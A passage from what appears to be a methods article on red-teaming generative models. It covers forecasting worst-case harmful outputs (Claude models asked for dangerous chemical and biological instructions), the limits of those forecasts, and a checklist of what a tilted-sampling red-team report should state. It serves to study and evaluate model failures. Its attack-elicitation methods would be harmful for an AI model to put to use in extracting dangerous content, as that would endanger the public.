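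Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values in each test set. The prompts asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case. About a third were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging whole answers.

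Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of harmful answers to make similar predictions, which were accurate on prompts outside the test set. But they divided paraphrases of the same 309 questions at random, so nearly every new prompt probably had a paraphrase in the test set.

Such forecasts assume that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same distribution. A kind of prompt that is missing from the test can't affect the test's ten highest values. Prompts from a tilted chain would also need reweighting first, since the tilt makes high-risk prompts more common than they are in normal use.

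### What a report should state

Readers need the following details to judge what a run supports:

- The target, including the latent prior, the fixed prompt, the judge, the failure threshold and the tilt strength. Without them, nobody else can undo the tilt.
- The proposal and its step size, with the point at which any adaptation stopped. These show whether the chain kept the stated target stationary.
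- How the tester chose the starting vectors. Chains that start from one known failure may all stay in its mode.
- The number and length of the chains, the warm-up removed, any chains dropped and the reason, and how often a chain moved from one failure mode to another.
- The list of modes, who wrote it and whether they wrote it before the run. A list made afterwards from the failures found will always show full coverage.
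- The judge's false-alarm rate on flagged outputs from this run, and its miss rate on a labelled sample that includes outputs it didn't flag.
- The evaluation budget, counting tuning, warm-up and abandoned runs, alongside the result that the same number of independent draws would be expected to give.

A tester of the street-scene generator might then report that four chains found 212 confirmed failures of two listed kinds, but that no chain moved between the kinds, so the run gives no estimate of their proportions or total probability.
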